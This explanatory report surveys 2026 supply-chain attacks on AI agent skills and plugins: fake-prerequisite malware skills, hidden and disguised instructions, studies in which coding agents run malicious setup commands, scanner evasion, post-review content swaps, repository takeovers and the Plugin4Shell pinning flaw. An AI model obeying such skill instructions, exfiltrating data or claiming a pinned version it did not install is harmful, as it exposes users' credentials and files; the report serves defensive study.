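### A finance skill that installed a password stealer

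VirusTotal's main example is a skill that offered stock market data. Antivirus programs found nothing wrong with the package, which contained almost no code, but its instructions required users to install another program first. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive from a stranger's GitHub account and run the program inside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that attackers use such passwords to keep malware scanners from reading the archive. Mac users got a disguised command that fetched a script, which then downloaded the malware.

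The Mac program was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal described the method as "The malware is the workflow." A scanner that examines only the files in the package will find little, because the harmful program is hosted elsewhere and reaches the computer only when someone follows the instructions.

Either the user or the agent can do that. Many honest tools also ask people to paste a setup command into a terminal, so the request doesn't look strange. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* adds that the people who install skills are often ordinary employees, not developers. If the agent reads the instructions first, it may treat installing the missing program as part of its task and do it without the user's help. Guo and colleagues describe a skill for Google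 Workspace that worked this way. Of the 76 skills the Snyk team confirmed as malicious, 91 per cent also contained a prompt injection, which can prepare an agent to accept code that a person would reject.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts. The most common method was the fake prerequisite, which 607 of the skills (86.3 per cent) used. Two accounts had published 81 per cent of the collection, and about a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency. The researchers started from published reports and then looked for other skills by the same accounts, so their collection over-represents large campaigns. It also can't be used to estimate what share of ClawHub's skills were malicious.

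Only 12 of the 703 attacked the agent itself rather than the computer. Some rewrote the agent's stated purpose or the order in which it obeys instructions. Another skill, which claimed to set up projects, added a hook to Claude Code's settings that ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session. Deleting the skill would not necessarily remove the hook, because the hook is in the settings. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) also describes skills that change what an agent does the next time it starts.

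### What the registries did

VirusTotal ended its first report by offering to help screen new skills. The same month, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published to ClawHub, according to the security company Penligent. VirusTotal's newer tool, Code Insight, uses one of Google's Gemini models to read the whole skill and summarise what it does, regardless of its description. Code Insight had detected the finance skill that the antivirus programs missed. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel, added scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk.

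Removing known malware took too long. On 5 February users could still install eight of the 76 skills that the Snyk team had confirmed as malicious. In June, four months after the scanning began, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Acronis had counted over 575 such skills by November. That total may include skills from February, so it isn't evidence that scanning failed to reduce the number of new malicious skills. The June discoveries are better evidence that scanning still missed some malware.

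### Why estimates of bad skills differ so much

Published estimates of the share of bad skills range from about 0.1 to 26.1 per cent. The low estimates count confirmed malicious skills, and the high ones count skills with a possible weakness.

The most careful of the low estimates comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that list skills from public GitHub repositories. The collection did not include ClawHub. They searched the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to check the written instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds on an isolated system containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded which files it opened and where it sent data. Of the candidates, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers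 examined these separately and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the original collection. The registries later removed all 157.

One publisher had made 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1 per cent). Each imitated a different brand, and all contained the same 26-line assurance that users' credentials would never leave the machine. Without this publisher, the share of malicious skills would have been 0.07 per cent, so a single attacker can double the estimate.

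The true share was probably higher than 0.16 per cent. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks the test had missed and 93.2 per cent contained dormant triggers, which are code or instructions that wait for some condition and had not activated within 60 seconds. A dormant trigger may be harmless. Adding only the missed attacks raises the estimate to about 0.24 per cent, while counting every dormant trigger as malicious would raise it to about 4.2 per cent. Neither estimate includes any attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched none of the patterns.

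Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills on LobeHub, skills.sh and ClawHub. They set their detector to raise few false alarms because a person had to review every skill it flagged. They confirmed 131 malicious skills, which is a minimum because a detector set this way misses more of them.

| Share of skills | What it counts | Where the figure comes from |
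|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Malicious skills that reviewers confirmed after a cautious scan | Etteib and colleagues |
| 0.16% | Skills that behaved maliciously in a test | Liu and colleagues |
| 1.9% | Malicious skills confirmed by hand on ClawHub during the flood | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 10.7% | Skills with a critical warning from Cisco's scanner | Cisco |
| 13.4% | Skills with a critical warning from Snyk's scanner | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
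| 26.1% | Skills with any potentially risky pattern | An earlier study by Liu and others |

The 1.9 and 13.4 per cent figures both come from the same Snyk report. Its scanner gave critical warnings for 534 skills, and the team confirmed 76 malicious ones. Some of the rest were presumably malicious too, but a download that merely looks suspicious can also trigger a critical warning. The 26.1 per cent also includes honest mistakes, which can still expose users to attack. Many ordinary skills read an access key from the computer to log in to the service they were written for. A malicious skill reads the same key to steal it, so a program that looks only for that action can't tell the two apart.

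These figures don't measure the chance that a particular user installs malware, because people don't choose skills at random. The Snyk team found no critical problems among the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, but it also saw malicious skills with high download counts. Publishers can inflate those counts, so choosing a popular skill gives only partial protection.

### Instructions that reviewers overlook

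Some attackers hide instructions in a skill so that a reviewer who reads it sees nothing wrong. In October 2026, after analysing 35,878 skills, VirusTotal published an article on this problem, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*. One method is to write the instructions in Unicode characters that a screen doesn't display. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates this on a real OpenAI skill. A person who opens the altered file sees only the original text, but certain models also read the hidden instructions.

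Hidden text of this kind seems to be rare. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 malicious features in their 157 skills, and only 16 were instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters. Hiding an instruction may also make it less effective, because an agent can't obey an instruction it doesn't notice. Guo and colleagues used a language model to write malicious test skills, then ran them with a real coding agent. The agent reacted to 89.7 per cent of the skills whose whole stated purpose disguised the attack, but to only 62.5 per cent of those with concealed text. Reactions included refusals as well as obedience, so these aren't success rates.

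In 115 of Liu's 157 cases, the skill did something its documentation gave no reason to expect, most often contacting an unmentioned server. One such skill was a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker. A reviewer comparing the copy with the original would have found the extra lines immediately, but someone reading nearly 500 lines for the first time could easily mistake the backup for a normal feature.

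Another skill used English instructions instead of a script. They directed the agent to blind-copy outgoing email to the attacker's address without asking or telling the user. This has the same result as postmark-mcp's extra line of code, but it works only if the model follows the instructions.

### What agents do with a hostile skill

An agent has some reason to trust the contents of a skill it has loaded. A user might install a skill for quarterly reports because she wants her assistant to follow someone else's procedure. An instruction to run a preparation script would seem much more normal in that skill than in a customer's email.

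In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (August 2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues tested whether coding agents would follow malicious instructions in skills. They took 471 real commands of kinds that attackers use and had each of six language models disguise every command as a required setup step in a skill, which produced 2,826 skills. They then completed 5,629 runs of these skills on two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to run the command.

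Gemini CLI did so in about 96 per cent of runs and Qwen Code in 72 to 74 per cent. The model that had written the skill made almost no difference. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99 per cent of runs. Most of the failed attacks failed because the agent overlooked the setup step or mentioned it without running it. The agents differed most on commands that send data out of the machine, which Gemini CLI tried to run in 95.5 per cent of cases and Qwen Code in 38.5 per cent.

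The figure for Gemini CLI is more reliable than the one for Qwen Code. Three language models judged the runs by majority vote, and on Qwen Code they agreed no more often than chance. The researchers warn that a single judge could have misstated that result by more than 20 percentage points, although the majority vote agreed well with human judgements. Some of the commands, such as those that gather information about a machine, also have ordinary uses, so running one doesn't always mean the agent missed an obvious attack. The researchers chose these two agents because Transurban, a toll-road operator they worked with, had them available. The results don't cover Claude Code or Codex.

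Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did test those two, along with Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands, in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*. Their skills include documentation with malicious parts in its code examples or settings templates, but never tell the agent to do anything harmful. When the user asks for something similar, the agent copies the example into its work and runs it. The agent treats this as normal programming, since examples in documentation are meant to be copied.

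The researchers made 1,070 such skills and tried them in eight combinations of agent and model. Between 11.6 and 33.5 per cent succeeded, depending on the combination. In the best-defended combination, plain instructions to do harm never worked. The 96 per cent for Gemini CLI is consistent with this, because the agents differ and the command there was presented as routine setup rather than as a plain instruction to do harm. Together the studies suggest that a model that refuses suspicious orders may still copy a suspicious example.

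Qu and colleagues also separated the model's own resistance from the limits its software imposes. When they removed those limits, one model carried out 11.3 times as many attacks, while another hardly changed. A company that switches models could therefore depend much more on its sandbox than before. The vendors confirmed four of the reported problems and fixed two of them. Newer versions of most of the tested models have since come out.

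Attackers can also divide the harmful action between a skill's instructions and its code, so neither has to look malicious by itself. In one design that Guo and colleagues tested, the instructions ask the agent to save a file, and a script in the skill later uses that file to do the damage. Of 618 skills with this design, 568 worked in a sandbox, though the system that wrote them could revise a failed skill up to three times.

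Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* summarises another experiment, SkillHarm, in which 86.3 per cent of attacks with a fixed payload succeeded, as did 69.3 per cent of attacks using skills that rewrote themselves to do harm later. All these rates apply only once the user has installed the skill and the agent has loaded it, so multiplying them by the number of skills in a registry would not give the number of victims.

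### How accurate the scanners are

Guo and colleagues measured the recall and precision of 12 scanner set-ups. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags, and precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The test set contained 3,944 malicious skills, including 703 from ClawHub and 3,214 from the researchers' own generator, and 4,000 harmless skills from among ClawHub's most downloaded.

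| Scanner | Recall | Precision | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 78.5% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 |

The first three use a language model to read the instructions and the code together, so they can detect behaviour that doesn't fit a skill's purpose, such as a calculator opening a network connection. But they also flag many legitimate skills that install programs or require access keys. The others look mainly for known signs of malware and rarely raise false alarms, but attacks written in ordinary prose often contain no such signs. Even AI-Infra-Guard, which caught 99 per cent of attacks through code, caught only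 75 per cent of those made entirely of instructions.

The ranking changes if the test includes only the 703 real skills. VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6 to 87.9 per cent, and AI-Infra-Guard's falls from 86.6 to 74.0. Most of the real skills use a fake prerequisite to deliver malware, and VirusTotal flagged 99.3 per cent of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1 per cent of those that stole credentials in other ways. VirusTotal may also have done better because the researchers found many of the 703 through public reports, so antivirus companies had already had time to learn about them. By contrast, no antivirus program had flagged the finance skill in February.

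The result for the real skills better shows how a scanner would have handled the attacks of early 2026, while the result for the full set better shows what happens once attackers stop using the fake prerequisite. However, a language model wrote most of the skills in the full set, and real attackers may write different ones.

Scanners can score higher in their vendors' own tests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Snyk's critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100 per cent of 76 confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. But the team had found the 76 by checking skills that its scanner flagged, so the 76 were unlikely to include any that it missed. In the test by Guo and colleagues, Snyk's tool caught 77.2 per cent of the real malicious skills.

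A precision of 80 per cent is also misleading for a registry, because about half the skills in the benchmark were malicious. Suppose 160 of a registry's 100,000 skills (0.16 per cent) are malicious. The Sentry scanner would catch about 157 of them, but at the benchmark's false-alarm rate it would also flag about 23,400 harmless skills. Only one in 150 flagged skills would be malicious. VirusTotal would flag only about 100 harmless skills and would catch either 35 or 141 of the malicious ones, depending on which of its two recall figures applied.

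VirusTotal's low false-alarm rate may be partly due to how the benchmark's harmless skills were selected. They had all passed screening by ClawHub, which uses VirusTotal. If that screening had already removed harmless skills that VirusTotal wrongly flags, the benchmark would not have included them.

A small company's results fit the calculation for the scanners that raise more alarms. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's free scanner, SkillSpector, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read each of the 276 serious warnings it produced. None pointed to anything malicious, and 269 were wrong. Several were about skills that quoted a typical prompt injection to warn the agent about it. The scanner did block nine of ten malicious skills they had written as a test.

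Guo and colleagues tried 11 older scanners built for software packages or for prompt injection, and each either missed most of the malicious skills or flagged a large share of the harmless ones. One scanner flagged all 4,000. Etteib and colleagues explain that defences against prompt injection do badly here because they look for instructions in places that should contain only data. A skill is supposed to contain instructions, so a malicious one doesn't stand out.

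Their own detector first uses a small model to pick out the passages that seem most likely to influence an agent, then has a larger model judge only those. Of the 131 malicious skills it helped them find, 82 were disguised as something harmless, and most of these had been missed by both SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner. Attackers can also test their skills against a public scanner before uploading them. Trail of Bits found several ways to bypass Cisco's scanner and submitted changes to block them.

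The Snyk team recommends that registries hold back every skill with a critical warning until a person has reviewed it. With 500 new skills a day and warnings on 13.4 per cent of them, reviewers would have to check 67 skills a day, which a large registry could manage. With the Sentry scanner's rate of false alarms, they would have to check about 117 a day and stay alert through long runs of harmless skills to catch the rare malicious one.

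## Skills and plugins replaced after review

In June 2026, AIR Security reported that it had put a landing-page design skill into a popular marketplace and used it to run a script on other people's computers. The skill itself contained no harmful instructions, and every scanner AIR tried had marked it as safe. After the checks, AIR added harmful instructions to a web page that the skill linked to.

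### How the landing-page skill passed review

AIR's skill had the agent interview the user about their brand and then build a landing page (the web page that an advertisement leads to) with Stitch, a design tool from Google. Before the interview, the agent had to get Stitch's software working. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) quotes the instructions for this step, which were to read the software's online documentation, treat it as "the ground truth", install the software if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details.

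Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same, because the software was new and still changing. Only the documentation's address was wrong. It contained the name Stitch but belonged to AIR, and few people know the address of Google's real documentation offhand.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the link at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent's permissions allowed.

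The scanners included Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones on skills.sh. They examined only the files that came with the skill, but even a scanner that followed the link would have found nothing wrong at the time. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic had already warned in its documentation about skills that fetch outside pages, because the pages can change after somebody has vetted the skill.

AIR also had to make people trust the skill, so it proposed adding the skill to a GitHub repository of 156 skills, and its maintainers accepted it after a few days. The repository had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. The new skill therefore appeared beside stars that people had given before it existed. AIR then ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to inspect a skill's links.

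### What outsiders could confirm

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the messages its script sent back, so only AIR has the records. The count can include the same person's agent more than once, as well as other researchers' test machines. AIR also has a commercial interest in a large number. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes AIR's product as a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers. The Hacker News notes that AIR's report on the experiment ended by promoting its own marketplace.

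Hoppe examined the traces the experiment left on GitHub, including the proposal to add the skill, the review and the skill's file. On 23 September, three months after AIR's report, the file was still in the marketplace's repository and still contained both links to AIR's domain. The public records confirm that the marketplace accepted the skill and that its text works as AIR describes, but they don't show how many agents followed the instructions.

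Anyone who installs the skill depends on whoever owns that domain. If AIR let the registration lapse, a stranger could buy the domain and post new instructions.

### Taking over an abandoned address

AIR's next study looked at addresses that had actually been abandoned. According to the summary in AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, the company took over the repositories behind 925 skills that people were already using, which gave it control of the skills. The paper puts the number of affected agents at 134,000, about 145 per skill.

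The attacker doesn't need to break into anything. CraftedSignal (2026) explains that when a GitHub user changes their account name, the old name becomes available, so an attacker can register it and create a repository with the same name as the original. The registry still lists the old address, so the next person to install the skill gets the attacker's files. CraftedSignal reports that researchers found seven repositories open to this kind of takeover, affecting 121 skills. These researchers found the same weakness as AIR, though their numbers are much smaller.

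AIR says it took over repositories in its study, but *Partnering with Air*, published by AIR investor Sequoia Capital, describes skills that fetched "dependencies and prompts" from dead links, which AIR then registered. Both accounts could be true, since a link to a repository goes dead when its owner gives up the account name. The difference matters for defence because an attacker who controls a skill's repository can replace the whole skill, while one who controls only something the skill fetches leaves the reviewed files unchanged, as AIR did with the landing page.

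### Copied skills that became malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign in which a criminal used a similar delay. On 2 July somebody copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a very similar name. The copy included Paperclip's own skills, which were on skills.sh by 5 July, unchanged and harmless.

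On 11 July the attacker added the same setup guide to seven places in the repository. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip. It contained a command that fetched a program from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. The program looked in more than 100 places for access keys, cloud credentials and settings files, and sent what it found to the attacker.

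A reviewer who opened only each skill's main file would have seen descriptions of legitimate tasks. To keep the prompt short, skills often put details in secondary files that the agent opens only when it needs them. The attacker put the command in one of these files. Several of the skills also referred the agent to another skill in the set, which referred it to the setup guide, so a skill could lead to the malware without containing the command.

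Over the month the attacker added other ways to start the malware. The copied source code contained a hidden loader that ran when someone used Paperclip's programming interface, and from 30 July an installation script could run it too. So people who ignored the skills but installed Paperclip from the attacker's copy were also at risk.

The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Defenders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they became malicious, and Zenity reports that they were trending there throughout July. Defenders may have caught the packages faster partly because they contained malware from the start, while the skills were clean at first. The first package sent its stolen data to the same server as the skills, so a registry that checked skills against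 addresses known from malicious packages might have caught these skills almost three weeks earlier.

Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that people who had installed them still had to delete them from their machines.

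### What an install count measures

By then skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip skills. Zenity doesn't know how many people that represents, but the number of victims was probably far smaller.

The total adds up the install counts of separate skills. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, so nearly everyone who installed one skill seems to have installed all six. If that continued, the total of 1.7 million represents about 283,000 installs of the set. The counter also doesn't identify users, so someone who installs the skills on three computers is counted three times, and installs by automated jobs are included, as they were in Cline's download figures.

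Installing a skill didn't run the malware by itself. The agent had to open the setup guide, which it was supposed to do only when someone wanted to install or start Paperclip. People who installed the skills in the first six days got clean files and kept them unless they updated.

Some of the installs may not have happened. Orca Security examined a prominent skill marketplace, which it doesn't name, and found that anyone could add one to a skill's install count by sending a simple web request. The marketplace didn't check who sent the request or limit how many a person could send. One of the Paperclip attacker's skills already had 2,264 installs when it first appeared in the records, three days after the attacker created the repository. That is a lot for an unknown copy, though Zenity doesn't accuse the attacker of faking installs.

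Orca's researchers also tested these weaknesses together. They submitted a harmless skill, waited for the marketplace to scan it, and then added malicious instructions. The marketplace rescanned a skill only when it became popular enough, so it kept showing the clean result. The researchers inflated the install count to several thousand, and real users installed the altered skill. Each affected machine sent its name and network address to Orca. These reports are better evidence of reach than the install count because they show that the code ran. The marketplace eventually flagged the skill.

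In a second test, Orca's researchers replaced a skill already on the user's computer. On this marketplace, installing a skill silently overwrote any other skill with the same name, wherever it came from. Orca published a skill that looked harmless but made the agent install another one, which overwrote a widely used skill from the marketplace's operator. The agent installed it with usage reporting off, so the marketplace's data did not record the installation. A user who had carefully reviewed the operator's skill could still end up with Orca's.

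### How a branch could pass for a reviewed version

The usual defense against such replacements is pinning, in which a marketplace lists one exact reviewed version of a plugin and the agent installs only that version. Red Hat (2026) explains that without a pin, a person who installs a Claude Code plugin gets whatever its repository offers by default at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

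On 17 September AIR disclosed a flaw in pinning itself, which it named Plugin4Shell. The flaw affected the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

The flaw involves Git, the program that most developers use to keep track of versions of their code. Git gives each saved version, or commit, a 40-character name called the commit hash, which it computes from the commit's contents and history. In practice, nobody can change even a single letter in a file and keep the same hash, so a hash is a good way to identify a reviewed version.

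A branch has a name that people choose, such as "main", and points to one commit. Anyone who controls the repository can point the branch to another commit at any time. Each repository has a default branch, which people get if they don't ask Git for a particular version.

Suppose a reviewer approves a plugin at a particular commit, and the marketplace pins that commit's hash. The plugin's owner then writes a malicious version. They can't give it the same hash, but they can create a branch named with the approved commit's full 40-character hash, point it to the malicious version and make it the default. When the agent asks Git for the approved hash, the request matches both the commit and the branch. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Git quietly uses the branch. The agent installs the malicious version and reports that it has installed the pinned one.

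The agents didn't check which commit they had received. After fetching the code, an agent can get the commit's hash from Git and compare it with the pin. Here the hash would begin with e07b, which doesn't match, and the agent could stop. Constantin describes the fix as one line of code.

Gemini CLI had a related flaw. It fetched the correct commit but then referred to it as FETCH_HEAD, the name Git uses for whatever it has just fetched. An attacker could name the default branch FETCH_HEAD, and Gemini CLI would install that branch instead.

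An earlier flaw in Cursor had the same cause as Plugin4Shell. Cursor tied its approval of an MCP server to the name of the server's entry. That flaw is hard to reconcile with AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. Plugin4Shell is unusual mainly because four companies made nearly the same mistake.

### What the attacker must already control

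The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it: the plugin's author turns malicious, somebody steals a maintainer's account, or the repository gets a new owner. The takeovers AIR studied earlier would be one way for the last to happen. The attacker doesn't need access to the marketplace, because the repository's owner can swap the plugin after an honest marketplace has listed it.

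According to AIR, GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the trick against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot needs a plugin hosted elsewhere. AIR argues that a marketplace limited to GitHub plugins would shut out other hosts that the agents officially support and would not stop the Gemini CLI variant.

AIR describes the attack as "zero-click" and says it left millions of agents vulnerable. Sakis (2026) specifies in *Plugin4Shell* that the victim doesn't have to click on anything if automatic updates are on, but otherwise has to install or update the plugin. The millions presumably include everyone who uses one of the four agents, though far fewer people are likely to have a plugin from outside GitHub whose owner is, or becomes, an attacker. The consequences for them are serious because a plugin runs with the user's own permissions.

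### How the four vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June | Fixed from version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI listed the fix in its public record of changes, and AIR verified it on 12 August | Fixed from version 0.146.0 |
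| GitHub Copilot | No fix announced | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not patch it | Still vulnerable; Google had moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 describe changes to scrolling, dropped connections and loading speed, but not this one. The evidence for the version number is AIR's account, which includes a confirmation from Anthropic. OpenAI's notes mention the change explicitly.

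By 18 September the flaw had no CVE number, and none of the vendors had published a security advisory. Many companies rely on CVE entries to decide which updates are urgent, so the flaw is easier to miss without one. A company that had postponed updating Claude Code in June would have had no official notice that the update fixed a security flaw.

GitHub's documentation describes a pinned Copilot plugin as immune to changes in the repository's branches, but according to AIR that isn't true as long as Copilot omits the check. Until Microsoft fixes this, companies can restrict who may add plugin sources, as Digital Matters recommends. They can also restrict Copilot to plugins on GitHub, which blocks this version of the attack but rules out plugins on other hosts.

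### What a pin keeps fixed

In all these cases a person or program checked one thing, and the agent later used another. Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". A check protects the user only against changes to the content it covers, and only if the agent uses that same content. Pinning helps to different degrees:

| Case | What changed after the check | What pinning the skill or plugin does |
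|---|---|---|
| Landing-page skill | A web page outside the package | Nothing, because the skill's files stayed the same |
| Repository takeover | The owner of the address | Keeps out replaced skill files, but not a replaced page or package that the skill fetches |
| Paperclip skills | The skills' own files | Keeps the clean version for users who pinned it before 11 July |
| Orca's skill with a copied name | The copy on the user's computer | Helps only if the agent checks the hash whenever it loads the skill |
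| Plugin4Shell | The code that Git delivered for the pinned hash | Helps only if the agent compares the hash of that code with the pin |

Pinning the skill to the reviewed commit, with a working check, would have made a takeover of its repository mostly harmless. The installation would fail if the attacker rebuilt the repository without that commit, and if they included it, the user would get the code that the reviewer approved.

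Whether pinning the Paperclip skills would have protected a user depends on the date. A user who pinned on 5 July would have kept harmless skills, but one who pinned on 12 July would have kept the malicious setup guide unless they had read the secondary files first. The pin date matters in the same way for postmark-mcp.

Pinning the landing-page skill could not have helped, because the pin's hash covers only the skill's files, which contain the address of the documentation page but not its text. When AIR replaced the page, the address and the hash stayed the same. The pin would still have delivered the file that the reviewer approved, with a link to instructions the reviewer had never seen.

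An author can avoid this by copying the documentation into the skill, where the hash covers it. But the copy will go out of date, and the reason for the link was to keep up with new software. The skill could instead contain a hash of the outside page, and the harness could refuse to use the page if the hash no longer matched. But then correcting a spelling mistake on the page would stop the skill from working until somebody reviewed the page again. An instruction to install the latest version of a package has the same problem as the link, because the package can change without any change to the instruction.

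Pinning also delays fixes. If Ines pins a plugin and its author later fixes a security flaw, she keeps the flawed version until she or someone else reviews the new one. On the marketplace that Orca studied, users couldn't pin skills. The update command replaced every installed skill at once, without showing users what had changed.

SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million total installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of those sources are presumably ordinary documentation, and the installation figure has the same weaknesses as any install count. But if one of the sources changes hands, pinning the add-on's version will not protect its users.

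## Compromised packages and the settings files agents load

On 29 October 2026 an attacker put tampered copies of the Claude Code extension into the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with its own coding agent. For about eleven hours, developers who installed or updated the extension there could receive code that tried to let the attacker log in to their computers. The code ran before the user had typed anything to Claude. It gave the model no instructions, unlike AIR's landing-page skill, which worked because agents followed the instructions written in it.

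Attackers also spread several worms through npm packages in 2026. A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. These worms left commands in the settings files of coding agents and editors, which stayed there after a developer removed the package.

### What the tampered extension did

Cursor builds on Microsoft's editor VS Code and accepts the same kind of extensions. Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user. It can read the user's files without going through a model.

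OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) compared the tampered extension with the normal one and found only one difference, 66 lines added at the start of the main file. The editor ran these lines as soon as it loaded the extension. The added code ignored its own errors, so Claude Code kept working even when part of the attack failed. The extension had no installation scripts, so a check for those would have found nothing.

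The code first collected details about the machine, including the user's name, email address and public IP address. It also listed up to 40 environment variables (named settings that programs read) whose names suggested they held passwords or access keys. It sent the attacker the variables' names but not their values.

Next it tried to set up remote access through SSH, the standard way to log in to another computer. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys the machine accepts, tried to switch on the SSH service, and opened a connection to the attacker's server. Most networks block incoming connections from strangers but allow outgoing ones like this, which the attacker could then use to log in. A background script tried to restore the connection about once a minute and was set to restart whenever the computer did.

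The login itself mostly failed. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, this was because the malicious code contained errors and because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which an extension doesn't have on most Macs and Windows machines. The need for administrator rights wouldn't protect a developer who had already turned on remote login. On most machines the extension still added the attacker's key, installed the background script and sent off the machine's details. Uninstalling the extension, or updating it to the next version, left the key and the script in place.

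The notice initially named only version 2.1.313 of the extension. The 30 October update, which Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ* gives in Japanese, added 2.1.312, so a developer who had checked only for 2.1.313 on the first day could have missed an infection. Both versions were for Windows and macOS and available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time.

Cursor says at most 5,000 users received the malicious code, because that is how many requested the cached versions that day. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) says many of them probably never chose to install anything, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. Checking the publisher's name would not have exposed the swap, because the attacker's copies carried Anthropic's identifier, but comparing the file's hash with that of Anthropic's genuine file would have.

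The model's judgement made no difference in this attack. Everyone who had the extension installed was equally exposed, even if they never opened Claude.

### Reports that blamed other registries

Some early reports named the wrong marketplace. On 30 October OpenSourceMalware wrote that the malicious version was on Open VSX, an open marketplace that several code editors share, and that an Anthropic employee's account might have been hijacked. An independent researcher titled a post "Anthropic hacked". Phorion, Hall's company, also named Open VSX at first but corrected this the same day.

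Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, states that Open VSX never had the malware. It was easy to think otherwise because Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, but it serves them from its own cache, and the attacker changed only that cache. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that Microsoft confirmed its own marketplace and the Claude Code package on npm were not affected. Microsoft also said Anthropic had told it that Anthropic's systems were not compromised.

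### How the attacker reached Cursor's cache

The cause is now mostly known. Cursor had shared data with Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, through an online storage area, and had given Fireworks a read-only key to it. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy the data.

The storage area contained traces, which are records of what coding agents did in earlier sessions. Most were from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. A trace can include any password the agent came across in a file or a command's output. Cursor had removed most such secrets, but a small number of traces still contained some.

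With those credentials the attacker got into several online services that Cursor's staff used and found more data, including further credentials. One of the new credentials let the attacker write to the marketplace's cache. A read-only key had eventually allowed the attacker to send code to thousands of developers.

Cursor says it had detected the intruder and begun replacing credentials before the attack on the marketplace. The attacker used a credential that still worked, much as Cline's attacker had used a token that Cline had failed to delete.

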